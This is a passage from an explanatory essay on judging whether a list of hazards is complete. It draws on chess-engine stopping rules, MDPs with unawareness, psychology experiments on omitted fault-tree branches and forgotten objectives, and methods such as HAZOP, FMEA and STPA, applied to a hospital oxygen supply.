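West uses computer chess to show that a machine can apply this kind of reasoning. In one of his positions, a naive player would capture a pawn with her bishop. The capture is a blunder because one of her knights is pinned, meaning she can't safely move it. All unawareness in chess is unfinished calculation in his sense, since a player with unlimited computing power could foresee every consequence of a move.

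Stockfish, the leading chess program, searches longer when its preferred move has changed often, which is roughly the policy that the argument from past reversals supports. In West's example, its choice switches from a knight move to a bishop move after 16 rounds of search, so it continues. In the 18th round it switches back to the knight move. By the 20th round the knight move has been its choice for three rounds, and Stockfish plays it.

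Pedro Afonso objected in the comments that a chess program's shortcuts work because its developers trained them on a huge number of games. New positions are similar enough to the old ones for the shortcuts to still work, and when they aren't, programs can fail spectacularly. Nobody can assume the future will resemble the past in the same way.

West answered that the stopping rule rests on a theorem that holds for any distribution, although the estimate of R depends on experience and deserves some scepticism. He thinks the example shows that the approach is workable. It also changes the question from whether expected values make sense at all to how large v is compared with √R, and the answer will justify acting in some cases but not in others.

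The theorem gives Stockfish less support than this suggests, because counting changes of the preferred move is not the same as calculating R, and the theorem doesn't specify how many quiet rounds are enough. Developers can find that number by trying different settings and seeing which win more games. West proposes varying the settings to see how much the results worsen, and says that his analogy would be weaker if the rule worked only when finely tuned. The hospital can't tune its rule this way, because it would need hundreds of completed searches and a record of which hazards each one had missed.

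DiGiovanni suggests a similar experiment for forecasting. Researchers could test methods in fields where crucial considerations have turned up at different rates, and see which methods still work when they turn up more often. A stopping rule that did well both in fields where they are rare and in fields where they are common would have better support than one tuned on chess.

### Searches that may never find the last item

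Like the size of past revisions, the chance of making another discovery is a guide to what remains. *MDPs with Unawareness* (Halpern, Rong and Saxena, 2010) studies what happens when that chance changes during a search. A Markov decision process (MDP) is a standard model of repeated choice in which an agent moves between states, and each action determines her reward and the probability of each possible next state. In the paper's version, the agent doesn't know all the actions open to her, but she has a special action, "explore", that may reveal a new one.

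D(j, t) is the chance of discovering an action on the t-th attempt, when j actions remain undiscovered and all earlier attempts have failed. How this chance changes with each failure depends on the search. Someone feeling for the power button on a new phone has a better chance with every spot she rules out. Someone testing combinations at random has the same chance each time. A mathematician looking for a proof may become more doubtful with every failure, because there might be no proof to find.

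Their main result is that if no single attempt is certain to succeed and the chances D(1, t) add up to a finite total over all t, then there is some fixed gap such that no method can guarantee a reward closer than that to the best possible one in every case consistent with what the agent knows. The theorem requires at least one undiscovered action and a maximum reward higher than the agent can earn with the actions she already has. It also requires at least two states. If there is only one, the sum of D(j, t) must be finite instead, where j is the number of undiscovered actions. The result holds even if the agent knows every state, the effects of her known actions, how many actions exist and how high the reward can go.

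If the sum of D(1, t) is infinite, the algorithm can learn to act nearly as well as possible, with as high a probability as the agent likes. This direction relies on the assumption that having more undiscovered actions never makes it harder to find one.

The reason is easiest to see with a single undiscovered item. The chance that it escapes t attempts is the product

(1 − D(1, 1)) × (1 − D(1, 2)) × … × (1 − D(1, t))

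If the chance of finding an item on attempt t is 1/(t + 1)², the chances are 1/4, 1/9, 1/16 and so on. The chance that the first t attempts all fail is the product of their chances of failure, which simplifies to (t + 2) / (2(t + 1)). This is 55% after nine attempts and 50.5% after 99. It approaches 50% but never reaches it, so even a searcher who never stops has a 50% chance of never finding the item.

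If the chance that attempt t succeeds is 1/(t + 1) instead, the attempts succeed with chances of 1/2, 1/3, 1/4 and so on, and the chance that the first t attempts all fail is also 1/(t + 1). The item remains unfound after nine attempts 10% of the time and after 99 attempts 1% of the time. The searcher is certain to find it eventually, but the average number of attempts is infinite. Halpern, Rong and Saxena also show that if the chances fall slightly faster, so that their sum still grows without limit but extremely slowly, the search time can rise exponentially with the degree of certainty the searcher wants.

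The same run of empty days can therefore support very different conclusions. Suppose the hospital team initially thinks there is a 50% chance that one decisive hazard remains, and then has 99 empty days. The team should now put the probability that the hazard exists at about 34% if the daily chances followed the first pattern, but about 1% if they followed the second. Under the first pattern, no further run of empty days could bring the probability below a third.

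The record can't show which pattern is right, because whether the total is finite depends on attempts that nobody has made yet. Two searches can look identical for 99 days and have different chances of discovery on every day after that. The theorem takes D as given, so the team has to justify its assumption about D by how it searches. Working through every part on the drawing is like feeling for the power button, and will find whatever the drawing contains. Random testing of a finite, well-understood set of possibilities is also safe, and Halpern, Rong and Saxena give helicopter controls as an example. A group that sits in the same room and waits for ideas is more like the discouraged mathematician, so its days without a discovery are much weaker evidence that nothing is left to find. It can improve its chances by changing how it searches, for example by bringing in the tanker driver or another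 hospital's engineer.

It can also help to know roughly how many items might be missing. In one example, Halpern, Rong and Saxena drop the assumption that discovery is easier when more items remain undiscovered, and set the chance of a discovery at 1/(t + j). If the agent knows that no more than five actions remain, 45 attempts give her at least a 90% chance of finding a new one if there is any left. If she has no upper limit, then however long she has searched without success, so many actions might remain that she would have had at least a 90% chance of finding nothing and would be earning only a tenth of the reward she could have had. A hospital could easily face a search that gets harder as more remains to be found, although Halpern, Rong and Saxena think this would be strange. A badly documented building may have more hidden hazards than a well-documented one, and each may be harder to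 find. A week without discoveries there is weak evidence of safety unless the team can independently put an upper limit on the number of hazards left, for example with the statistical estimates discussed later.

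## How well people judge the completeness of their own lists

Psychologists have tested how people judge the completeness of lists since the 1970s, and people usually give too little weight to whatever a list leaves out. The chair could ask each team member to estimate the chance that the next failure of the oxygen supply will be one they haven't listed. If they said 5%, she would have a probability for the catch-all, but it would probably be too low, even though the members know the building and have spent days on the sheet.

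### A car that fails to start

Fischhoff, Slovic and Lichtenstein (1978), in *Fault Trees*, studied how people judge a fault tree for a car that won't start. *Facts vs. Fears* (Slovic, Fischhoff and Lichtenstein, 1980) later described the task. College students looked at a chart of the main causes and estimated how many of every 100 starting failures each one accounted for. The chart always had a final branch called "All Other Problems", and the instructions warned that the named branches probably did not cover everything.

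One group of 93 students saw the full tree, whose six named branches were the battery, the starting system, the fuel system, the ignition system, other engine problems and mischief. They attributed 7.8% of failures to "all other". Two smaller groups saw trees with three branches removed. Anyone who noticed the missing branches should have added their share to "all other". The researchers repeated the test with professional mechanics, who averaged about 15 years of experience.

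| Who judged | Branches removed | Share given to "all other" | Share it should have received |
|---|---|---|---|
| 29 students | Starting system, ignition, mischief | 14.0% | 46.8% |
| 26 students | Battery, fuel, other engine problems | 22.7% | 61.1% |
| 16 mechanics | Starting system, ignition, mischief | 21.5% | 44.1% |

In the first group, "all other" should have grown sixfold but did not double. Most of the missing share went to the branches still on the tree, with the battery rising from 26% to 43%. The second group's tree left out the battery, which the students with the full tree considered the most common cause, and "all other" still got little more than a third of the share it should have.

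Slovic and colleagues say the mechanics were almost as insensitive to the omissions as the students, which seems a little harsh. The 13 mechanics who saw the full tree attributed 38% of failures to the three branches missing from the other version. When those branches were removed, about two fifths of that share went to "all other", compared with about a sixth for students who saw the same shortened tree. With so few mechanics, the difference could be due to chance. Even if it is real, mechanics with 15 years of experience still put more than half of the missing share in the wrong place.

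The last column of the table comes from the people who saw the full tree, not from breakdown records. The experiment therefore shows that the answers depended on the chart, but it doesn't show how often batteries really fail. Even the full-tree answers depended on how the chart was drawn. When the researchers split one branch into two, people judged the same problems to cause about 30% more failures. The students with the full tree may also have assigned too few failures to "all other", in which case the other groups' errors were even larger than the table suggests.

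A second study confirmed the result and found that people who saw a pruned tree also thought a failure to start, from any cause, was less likely. A short list can therefore mislead the hospital team about both the total risk and the size of the catch-all.

The team can't correct for this by multiplying its 5% by a standard factor. The right answers in the table are two to just over three times what people answered, but only because the researchers had removed three large branches. The team doesn't know how complete its own list is, and if the list is nearly complete, 5% may be about right.

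### Why "all other" gets too little

At least three things could explain the students' mistake. The missing causes may not have come to mind, which psychologists call a problem of *availability*. The categories may have been ambiguous, so that a student who thought of a corroded cable counted it under the battery. Or the students may have trusted the chart, reasonably assuming that whoever drew it had included the main causes.

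Russo and Kolzow (1994), in *Where Is the Fault in Fault-Trees*, separated these explanations. They varied how credible the story behind the tree was, and separately observed which causes people could think of and how they sorted causes into categories. Availability was a broad threat to estimates of likelihood, and ambiguity made the estimates worse wherever the tree's designers could not remove it. Participants had clear ideas about what a credible fault tree should contain, but Russo and Kolzow could not trace any of the underestimation to credibility.

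People are just as likely to fail to think of missing causes when the list is their own. A team might have avoided the mistake by drawing its own tree if the cause had been trust in an outside designer. Ambiguity can also mislead a hazard team, since a member who wonders about getting the wrong gas may assume that "bad delivery" already covers it.

### Objectives that people forget they have

The students and mechanics judged a chart drawn by someone else, but Bond, Carlson and Keeney (2008) tested people's own lists in *Generating Objectives*. They asked business students what they wanted from an important decision, a subject each student knew better than anyone else.

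In the first study, students imagined that they had not yet chosen a business school and wrote down every objective relevant to the choice. They then saw a master list of 28 possible objectives, ticked those that mattered to them and marked the ones they had already written down in some form. Among the 62 students who completed the task correctly, the average student ticked 13.6 objectives but had written down only 6.0 of them. The students also ranked their ten most important objectives, and 71% had left at least one of their top five off their own list.

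Lack of effort doesn't seem to explain the gaps in the students' lists, because those who wrote the shortest lists didn't recognise the most new objectives afterwards. A better objection is that people will tick anything that sounds sensible. The second study partly addressed this by having 70 executive students wait about a week before ranking their objectives, by which time they were less likely to remember which ones they had thought of themselves. Their lists had covered an average of 6.6 of 14.3 relevant objectives, and 35% of the students had missed the one they ranked first, compared with only 10% in the first study, which had no delay.

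The third study looked at a decision that participants had not yet made. Twenty-eight students looking for summer internships had a week to think about their objectives, with a reminder halfway through, and could consult other people. They still missed more than half of the objectives they later ticked. When they rated importance on a nine-point scale several days later, the objectives they had missed averaged 6.8 and the ones they had listed averaged 7.4. The students weren't approving everything put in front of them, since an objective the researchers had made up as a check, and that no student had mentioned, scored only 2.9.

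The gaps may have been larger than the studies measured. Bond and colleagues let participants decide which of their own entries matched the master list, and some were generous. One student counted "provides an enjoyable environment" as a match for making good networking contacts. The master list also contained only what the researchers and the people they consulted had thought of. However, the studies did not test whether the omissions led anyone to choose the wrong school or internship, so a list missing half the objectives could still have been complete enough for the decision.

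### When the same memory makes the list and checks it

When a member of the hospital team checks whether the list is missing anything, she usually searches her memory starting from the same drawing, sheet and troubles last winter that she used before. These cues are unlikely to bring to mind hazards that they did not the first time, so she finds nothing new and concludes that the list is complete.

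Slovic and colleagues describe the habit behind this as judging an event likely when examples are easy to remember or imagine. This often works, because common events are usually easier to remember, but it fails for events that nobody has experienced. They cite the geographer Robert Kates, who studied people living on flood plains in the 1960s and found that they had trouble imagining floods larger than any they had seen. The hospital team may have the same trouble imagining the wrong gas in its pipes, because it has never seen that happen.

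People also tend to remember things in clusters, and one idea leads more easily to related ideas than to different kinds of ideas. In *Improving the Generation of Decision Objectives*, Bond, Carlson and Keeney (2010) sorted each master list from their earlier data into four groups of related objectives. In the first study, participants had listed an average of 2.60 objectives from their best group, compared with the 1.84 expected if the groups had made no difference. From their worst group they had listed 0.58 instead of 1.36. The hospital team's sheet is similarly clustered, with 18 entries about parts that block or leak and none about what is in the pipes.

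In another test, 94 students listed what they wanted from a poster for their room and then saw what they had missed. When asked why they had missed it, about half of those who gave a usable answer said their thinking had been too narrow, and about a third said it had been too shallow. People can't always tell why they failed to think of something, but the uneven lists from the earlier studies support the explanation that their thinking was too narrow.

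Thomas, Dougherty and Buttaccio (2014), in *Memory Constraints on Hypothesis Generation and Decision Making*, point out that doctors, intelligence analysts, auditors and nuclear plant operators all depend on thinking of possible explanations. These professionals also have to judge how plausible those explanations are, which Gettys, Mehle and Fisher (1986) study in *Plausibility assessments in hypothesis generation*. Failing to think of some explanations can also distort these judgments, because an analyst who can think of only two will probably find each more convincing than if she had thought of six.

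It is less clear what makes people stop. Experiments on memory by the psychologist Michael Dougherty and colleagues suggest that people give up after a certain number of attempts that bring up nothing new. This is a sensible way to save effort, but people can get stuck before they have recalled everything they know. Bond and colleagues describe a 1966 experiment in which the psychologist Endel Tulving asked two groups to learn 36 words. One group reread the words after every attempt to recall them, and the other after every three attempts. Both learned the words in about the same time, partly because people often recalled words on a later attempt that they had missed on the first. Similarly, the team may stop suggesting hazards while its members still know of several they haven't mentioned.

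### Doctors and radiologists who stop too soon

Doctors call a related mistake *premature closure*, which means accepting a diagnosis before considering the reasonable alternatives. In a 2005 study of 100 diagnostic errors in internal medicine, Mark Graber and two colleagues found that premature closure was the most common mistake in thinking and that lack of medical knowledge was rarely the cause.

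This is weaker evidence than it looks, because all 100 cases had gone wrong and the reviewers knew the right answers. Doctors also stop at the first good explanation in thousands of cases where it is correct. Researchers would have to count those cases too to know whether doctors generally stop too early.

Experiments in radiology avoid this problem. In 1990 Kevin Berbaum and colleagues added artificial lung nodules to chest X-rays that already showed another abnormality. Radiologists missed more of the original abnormalities on these X-rays than on the same X-rays without the nodules. Radiologists named this effect *satisfaction of search*, on the theory that a reader who has found something feels satisfied and stops looking.

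The name may be misleading, because readers often continue searching after the first find and still miss the second. Many researchers now prefer the neutral term *subsequent search misses*. In a 2021 review, Stephen Adamo and colleagues compare three explanations. The reader may stop early, may start looking for more things that resemble the first find, or may have less attention available because some of it is still on the first find. If either of the last two is right, telling people to search longer won't solve the problem. For example, a hazard team that has just discovered a leaking joint may spend the next hour finding other leaks.

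### Remedies that researchers have measured

Asking people to check their lists hardly helps. Bond and colleagues (2010) had 295 business students list their objectives for an internship. The students listed 6.4 on average and then received one of six requests to add more. Five of the requests came with a warning that people typically list fewer than half of their significant objectives at first, that the missing ones are just as important, and that most people can find more with a little extra thought.

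| Request | Average number added | Share of people who added any |
|---|---|---|
| Review the list and add anything missing | 0.55 | 20% |
| Warning, then add any more | 2.77 | 88% |
| Warning, then add at least three | 3.08 | 87% |
| Warning, then add at least six | 3.90 | 94% |
| Warning, then add at least nine | 4.87 | 87% |
| Warning, then add any more under four headings | 3.56 | 81% |

Only one in five students who simply reviewed their lists added anything, compared with nearly nine in ten of those who received the warning. The two groups had the same kind of knowledge and differed only in what they believed about their lists. The students considered the additions about as important as their original entries, so the warning did not merely produce padding.

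This is probably the most useful result for the chair. She can tell the team that lists like theirs usually have large gaps and ask for more, instead of asking "Is anything missing?" Bond and colleagues suggest aiming to double the first list. That advice may suit seven objectives better than 22 hazards, because a team that has to find 22 more can split the entries it already has. In addition, the figure of less than half comes from students' objectives, and nobody has shown that it holds for hazards in a hospital.

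Category headings had mixed results. Twenty doctoral students choosing a dissertation topic listed an average of 7.25 objectives, then added 4.5 more when given a second page divided into categories such as personal and professional goals. The gain may have come from the second chance to think rather than from the headings. Even after both attempts, the students had missed more than nine of the roughly 22 objectives they later ticked.

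In another experiment, 158 students listed their objectives only once, some on a blank page and some under headings. Those with headings wrote an average of 12.7 entries, compared with 9.2 for the others, but both groups missed an average of 7.9 objectives from the master list. The headings made people's lists more specific but no broader, so in Steele and Stefánsson's terms, they refined their lists instead of expanding them. The results from the 295 students should also be read with caution, because the number of entries they added can't show how much broader their lists became. In that experiment, headings did not reliably produce more additions than the warning alone.

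A third group in the experiment with 158 students started with four sample objectives. They missed 10.8 objectives from the master list on average, more than the students who got no help. Memory researchers have similarly found that seeing part of a list makes the rest harder to recall. A hospital that hands out last year's hazard sheet at the start of a meeting may therefore get a narrower list than if it hands out nothing. The sheet is still useful later, because people recognise far more than they recall. Bond and colleagues recommend that people write their own lists before looking at a ready-made one.

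The students who thought about their internships for a week still missed half of their objectives, so a week of reflection is not enough. The study can't show whether the week helped, because it had no comparison group that answered at once. A delay may help more if something changes in the meantime, for example if the members talk to the tanker driver. If they spend the week looking at the same sheet, they will be using the same cues.

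**Training in probability.** Slovic and colleagues report experiments in which people judged which of two causes of death was more common and gave odds that they were right. When they gave odds of 100 to 1, they were right only 73% of the time, and more than half of all their odds were above 50 to 1. Another group first heard a 20-minute lecture on probability and on matching confidence to accuracy. They gave odds of 50 to 1 or more for only about a third of the questions, but were still overconfident, getting 83% of those questions right. The lecture may help less with judging what is missing from a list, because it concerned questions with two stated answers.

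The best evidence for combining separate lists comes from Keeney's 1995 interviews with 12 executives at Seagate, a disk-drive maker that was forming a software business out of about a dozen firms it had bought. Each interview lasted about an hour and covered customers, shareholders, employees and other groups in turn. The executives then received their lists in writing and could revise them. The combined lists contained 39 objectives, which the managers agreed described what the company wanted. The average executive had named 14 of the 39, and only one had named more than half.

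The published record shows which executives named each objective, so we can work out how smaller groups would have done. On average, two executives chosen at random would together have named about 23 of the 39 objectives, three would have named 28, and six would have named 35. Each extra person adds less than the one before, but the last few can still matter because three of the objectives, including being a good corporate citizen, came from only one executive each.

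Bond and colleagues advise groups to write separate lists before any discussion, because hearing other people's ideas can draw members away from their own. The advice seems sensible, but the Seagate case doesn't test it, because no comparison group of executives wrote its list together from the start. Separate lists also help only if people know different things. For example, twelve engineers with the same training and the same drawing might all fail to list the wrong gas as a risk.

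### From students to expert teams

Most participants in these studies were students working alone, often for a few minutes and with little at stake. A hospital team has more time, more people and better reasons to care. The Seagate executives also had these advantages, and an experienced interviewer to prompt them, but on average each named only 36% of the combined list. The mechanics also had professional experience repairing the machine they were judging.

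Experts can also be too sure of their numerical estimates. Slovic and colleagues mention seven internationally known engineers who predicted how high an embankment could rise before the clay beneath it gave way. Each gave a range that was supposed to have a 50% chance of containing the true height, and none did. Although the engineers misjudged a quantity rather than leaving something off a list, their error suggests that expertise doesn't guarantee an accurate sense of what one doesn't know.

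Professional hazard teams often use a structured method instead of relying on memory. A method that makes the team consider each pipe in turn should reduce simple forgetting, though the gaps that remain in their studies are a separate question. The laboratory results apply more directly to the parts of the job that no method covers, such as the end of a meeting, when the chair asks whether anyone can think of anything else.

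In one respect, the experiments probably make the task look easier than it is. Bond's students recognised their missing objectives as soon as they saw them, because the objectives were their own. Some hazards on a hospital's ideal master list would be unknown to everyone on the team, so the members couldn't recall them however the chair phrased her request.

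## What structured hazard studies cover and what they miss

Chemical engineers have methods that tell a team what to consider next, which can bring up hazards the team wouldn't have thought of unprompted. The best known is the hazard and operability study, or HAZOP, which Haugen and Rausand, in *Risk Assessment*, trace to work at the British chemical company ICI in 1963. A HAZOP would probably have led the hospital team to consider the possibility of a wrong gas, but the long, tidy worksheet it produced would still have had gaps.

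### How a HAZOP works

The team starts with a drawing of the pipes, valves and instruments. It divides the drawing into sections, which engineers call nodes, and writes down what each one should do. The main pipe, for example, should carry pure oxygen at a pressure of 4 bar. A leader then takes the team through a fixed routine, similar to the one in the University of Idaho's *HAZOP*:

1. Choose a section and a parameter, such as flow or pressure.
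2. Combine the parameter with a guideword, such as "no" or "more", to form a deviation from what should happen, such as "no flow".
3. Ask what could cause the deviation.
4. Work out what would follow if nothing stopped it.
5. Note the safeguards already in place.
6. Judge how severe and how likely the outcome is, and recommend changes if necessary.
7. Repeat with the next guideword, then the next parameter, then the next section.

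*Process Hazard Scenario Completeness as a Key Result Indicator for HAZOP Study* (Mukharror, Hakim and colleagues, 2026) reproduces part of a real worksheet for a vessel that separates oil, gas and water. In one row, the deviation is a blocked outlet, caused by a gas outlet valve closing when it shouldn't. Pressure then rises until the vessel leaks or bursts, and a fire may follow. The team scored this 5 for severity and 3 for likelihood, and listed five safeguards, including an alarm at 12 bar, an automatic shutdown at 13.5 bar and a relief valve.

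The routine supplies the deviations, but the team still has to think of the causes and consequences.

### A grid of 140 cells

The hospital team could divide its oxygen supply into five sections: tank to vaporiser, vaporiser to regulator, main pipe, reserve cylinders with their changeover valve, and branch pipes with their wall outlets. It could use four parameters (flow, pressure, temperature and composition) and seven guidewords (no, more, less, reverse, as well as, part of, and other than). That makes 5 × 4 × 7 = 140 cells. Some combinations, such as "reverse temperature", are meaningless, and the team can mark them as not applicable. Four of the others might look like this:

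| Section | Deviation | A possible cause | What could follow |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tank to vaporiser | Composition: other than oxygen | A driver fills the tank with the wrong gas | Patients breathe it while the pressure alarms stay silent |
| Vaporiser to regulator | Temperature: less | Ice builds up on the vaporiser | Very cold gas damages the regulator |
| Reserve cylinders | Pressure: less | A joint leaks slowly | The reserve is empty when the wards need it |
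| Branch pipes | Flow: more | An epidemic fills the wards | The beds draw gas faster than the vaporiser can make it |

The first and last rows are the two hazards that the team's original 18 combinations left out. Finding them took no special insight, because the team had to consider composition and high flow to complete the grid.

At three minutes a cell, the grid takes seven hours. Once the team has dealt with every cell, the study is complete relative to that grid. Suppose the hospital and its supplier disagree about an invoice, and the supplier stops delivering until the hospital pays. No cell is about invoices, contracts or suppliers, because every cell describes oxygen in a pipe. A persistent team member might identify this possibility from "no flow" in the first section by saying that the tank could be empty and then asking why. But the grid doesn't require anyone to ask why, and the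 team can write "tank empty" in the cell and move on.

The dispute could also change the team's recommendation. The existing reserve might cover a tanker that is a day late, but a dispute can last for weeks. If the same company fills both tanks, the second supply will run out too.

The result also depends on how the team set up the grid. If the team had left out composition, it could have filled all 105 remaining cells and might never have thought of the wrong gas. Choosing the sections also takes judgment. Primatech, a process-safety consultancy, notes that there is more than one way to divide a plant into sections, or nodes. It expects different divisions to give equivalent results, but concedes that nobody has proved this empirically.

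In *Functional hazard analysis, does it work?*, a discussion on a system safety mailing list, one contributor sensibly suggests that a team using such a grid choose an objective criterion of relative completeness, show that it has found every hazard the criterion covers, and then ask what the criterion doesn't cover. Taylor (1981), in *Completeness and discrimination of hazard analyses*, similarly wants analysts to know which types of hazard they have found and which they have yet to investigate. The hospital team could ask what the oxygen supply depends on besides the contents of its pipes, which would bring up contracts, staff and software.

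### What a filled cell can hide

For "no flow" in the main pipe, the team might write "pipe breaks" and "contractor closes the wrong valve". Suppose nobody thinks of a fitter who seals the pipe with a metal plate for a pressure test and forgets to remove it. The cell then has two good entries and no sign that a third is missing.

Rushton, Gowers and colleagues make this distinction in *Hazard and Operability Study of Offshore Installations*, a survey of ten offshore operating companies. They consider HAZOP highly complete in the deviations it covers, but warn that a team may still overlook a cause or consequence of one of them. Several deviations can lead to the same cause, so someone who misses the plate under "no flow" in the main pipe may think of it under "less pressure" in the branch pipes. Rushton and colleagues add that this repetition can become tedious, and a bored team suggests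 fewer causes.

Teams can also stop too early when they describe consequences. In an article on ten common oversights in hazard analysis, the American Institute of Chemical Engineers (AIChE) starts with teams that write "potential overpressurization" and go no further. The equivalent in the hospital would be writing "low pressure on the wards" without asking which patients depend on ventilators.

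*Risk analysis of a distillation unit* (Taylor, Hansen and colleagues, 1982) describes two hazards that a team had considered but not dealt with. The paper follows a new Danish chemical unit, which separated methanol from another product, from design to first runs. The team had discussed whether the product might freeze and block the condenser. It decided that this wasn't serious, because it expected the cooling water to be warm enough and a burst disc to relieve any pressure. The water was sometimes colder than that, and the condenser blocked more often than the team had expected.

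The other, more alarming hazard was that a single fault in the electronic controller could open the valve at the bottom of the kettle and release boiling methanol. The team had noticed the general problem earlier, but recorded it ambiguously and only partly fixed it. They found the remaining danger in the last days of testing.

A list of typical causes can help a team fill its cells. An earlier analysis of a related design had recorded 9 possible disturbances for the distillation equipment, which led to 2 changes. When the team analysed the corresponding equipment in the new unit using a printed list of causes, it recorded 19 disturbances and made 12 changes. The team had also gained practice by then, so the list may not explain the whole increase. Taylor and colleagues found the list most useful near the end of long sessions, when imagination and patience were running out.

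### Failed parts and unsafe instructions

In failure mode and effects analysis (FMEA), a team lists every part of a system and every way it can fail, then works out how each failure would affect the rest. The hospital team's first 18 entries are a rough FMEA, which is why the wrong gas wasn't among them. Pasman and Rogers, in *HAZOP*, describe FMEA as an addition to HAZOP that supplies information about equipment reliability.

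Nancy Leveson, an engineer at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, developed system-theoretic process analysis (STPA) for accidents that can happen even when every part works. In Leveson (2026), *A powerful new approach to loss prevention*, she argues that HAZOP and other older tools rest on assumptions about the causes of accidents that are no longer complete, particularly now that computers run so much of the equipment. She treats safety as a problem of control. An STPA team first names the losses it wants to prevent and the hazards that could lead to them. It then draws a control structure, which shows who or what gives instructions to whom and what information comes back. For each instruction, the team asks whether harm could follow if the controller

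- doesn't give it,
- gives it when it shouldn't,
- gives it too early, too late or in the wrong order, or
- stops it too soon or continues it for too long.

Finally, the team looks for reasons why this might happen, such as a controller with wrong information.

The control structure would include the hospital's finance office if the team drew it widely enough. One of the office's instructions is to pay the supplier. If the office doesn't give that instruction, the supplier may stop delivering, so the analysis would then include the payment dispute.

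| Method | What the team enumerates | A hazard it prompts the team to find | A hazard it can easily miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| HAZOP | Deviations in each section | Wrong gas in the tank | Payment dispute |
| FMEA | Failures of each part | Regulator sticks | Wrong gas in the tank |
| STPA | Unsafe instructions between controllers | Payment dispute | Anything involving a controller missing from the diagram |

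The Danish unit had a problem of the kind Leveson has in mind. The operator pressed a button to fill drums with residue, and a sensor on the weighing machine stopped the flow at 100 kg. The sensor worked, but residue left in the pipe kept dripping and moved the pointer past the sensor to 107 kg. If the operator then pressed the button again, the sensor would no longer stop the flow, even though nothing had broken. The team discovered the problem by watching the equipment run.

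### Where the figure of one half comes from

Process-safety specialists often say that hazard studies find only about half of what matters. Park, Pasman and Rogers write in the abstract of *Does a HAZOP reveal to us all the hazards* (2018) that such figures are common in studies that check after an incident whether anyone had predicted it, but they don't name those studies there.

One possible origin is Suokas and Pyy (1988), *Evaluation of the validity of four hazard identification methods with event descriptions*. They collected 51 incidents from seven Finnish process plants and added 18 from a data bank. They then judged whether HAZOP, FMEA, an analysis of operators' errors and a method that concentrates on management would have identified the factors behind the incidents if applied to the whole plant. Overall, the methods would have identified 55% of the factors. The share was 66% for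 physical factors, 49% for human ones and 33% for management and information, the category that includes the payment dispute.

This result doesn't quite support the claim. Suokas and Pyy counted contributing factors, and a single accident scenario can have several. They also estimated what the methods would have found, whereas the claim is about what teams did find.

A second figure is also close to half but has a broader scope. Mukharror and colleagues write that incomplete scenarios contributed to 52.5% of incidents, citing a 2017 dissertation by F. A. M. Alshethry at Texas A&M University. The category includes plants where nobody had carried out a hazard analysis, as well as cases in which the analysts ignored earlier incidents or failed to identify a scenario, so the figure doesn't measure how often a HAZOP team overlooks something. Mukharror and colleagues don't state how many incidents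 Alshethry examined or how he selected them. A share of 52.5% requires at least 40 cases, but there could have been many more.

### Comparing methods and teams

Taylor and colleagues had better information about what one team found. They counted about 200 significant hazards that someone could have identified from the unit's diagrams. The team found 35% of them with HAZOP alone. (Mukharror and colleagues cite the same report for 22%, but its final evaluation gives 35%.) The team then went through the operating procedure step by step, asking what would happen if the operator made errors such as acting too early, too late or on the wrong object. This brought the total to 99%. The team found the rest with a checklist drawn from some 2,000 accidents and a final round of safety checks.

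The total had to reach 100% because Taylor and colleagues assumed that by then they had found every hazard. About 20 more were found during commissioning that nobody could have seen on the diagrams, which lowered the share found at the desk to about 90%. The unit was also hard to study with HAZOP. It worked in batches, so a valve that should be open at one stage had to be shut at the next, and the HAZOP team didn't yet have the operating procedures. An oxygen supply that runs in much the same way all day might lead to fewer such omissions.

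Mukharror and colleagues gave the same drawing of the oil and gas separator to eight HAZOP teams, whose experience ranged from 4 to 19 years. Three process-safety experts had agreed on 54 valid scenarios. Each team found between 13 and 19 of them, and the average was 29%. All eight teams discussed a blocked outlet. None discussed corrosion, erosion or either of the two temperature problems on the experts' list. More experienced teams tended to do better, but even the best team found only 35% of the scenarios.

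The way the experts counted makes the teams look somewhat worse than they were. One control valve that fails closed appears four times in the list of 54, because it can overpressurise the separator, damage a pump, send liquid into a compressor and cause corrosion in a pipe. A team that spotted the valve but described only one of these outcomes would miss three scenarios. Teams also got credit only if they wrote down both the cause and the consequence. But the three experts may also have missed hazards, in which case the teams' true shares were lower.

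The Process Improvement Institute, a consultancy that leads HAZOPs and trains others to lead them, reports a much more favourable comparison. At several sites, it had two equally expert teams study the same unit separately. Their findings overlapped by 80%, and each team missed 5% of the major accident scenarios that the other found. The consultancy's account doesn't include the underlying data. The two teams may also have missed some of the same hazards, and a later section discusses what can be inferred about those from the overlap.

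The consultancy's teams and Mukharror's eight could both be typical of their kind, because one comparison is between two teams and the other is between a team and a detailed list written by experts. All these studies also count hazards, and a count may not reflect what matters to a hospital. Taylor and colleagues define a second measure of completeness, the share of the expected loss that an analysis has found. If a team finds 35% of the hazards, those hazards might account for most of the expected loss or hardly any of it.

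### Hindsight and selection

The 55% is probably too high, because Suokas and Pyy knew what had gone wrong in each incident before they judged whether a method would have revealed it. Once we know that a fitter left a plate in the pipe, "no flow" looks like an obvious hint. A team filling in 140 cells before the accident might have written "pipe breaks" and moved on.

Studies of accidents can also make hazard analysis look less effective than it is, because they tend to leave out its successes. Suppose a plant has 100 hazards, each with a 10% chance of causing an accident over some period. A team finds 80 of them and adds safeguards that cut their chance to 1%. On average, the 80 known hazards will cause 0.8 accidents and the 20 missed ones will cause 2. About 71% of accidents will come from hazards the team missed, even though it found 80% of the hazards.

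For the same reason, better safeguards against known hazards can reduce a plant's accidents while increasing the share that come from hazards missing from its studies. We can't tell how much of Alshethry's figure reflects this effect, since some of the plants had no analysis and therefore no listed hazards to control.

Rare hazards are a different problem, because a disaster that happens once in a thousand years will hardly ever appear in a set of 69 incidents. A method could therefore be very poor at finding such disasters and still score well. Taylor and colleagues wrote their account just after commissioning, called it a "half term report", and warned that only several years of operation could show whether the analysis had succeeded. For the rarest accidents, even several years would be too short.

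Researchers can avoid hindsight by comparing teams before anything goes wrong. Suokas did this in *On the reliability and validity of safety analysis* (1985), where he had separate analysts study the same object and checked their results against other methods and actual accidents. He traced some omissions to the way analysts searched, which resembled a rule of thumb more than an algorithm. That fits the earlier examples, in which the grid gives the team an algorithm for producing deviations but not for thinking of their causes.

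### Better studies or a different kind of study

Primatech's *Completeness of Scenario Identification in PHA* (2018) describes an article by process-safety specialist Paul Baybutt on missed scenarios in process hazard analysis (PHA), the general name for such studies. Baybutt sorts the reasons for these omissions into three groups: the method itself; how people behave in the sessions, such as a lack of creative thinking; and poor quality control, including incompetent team members and inadequate resources.

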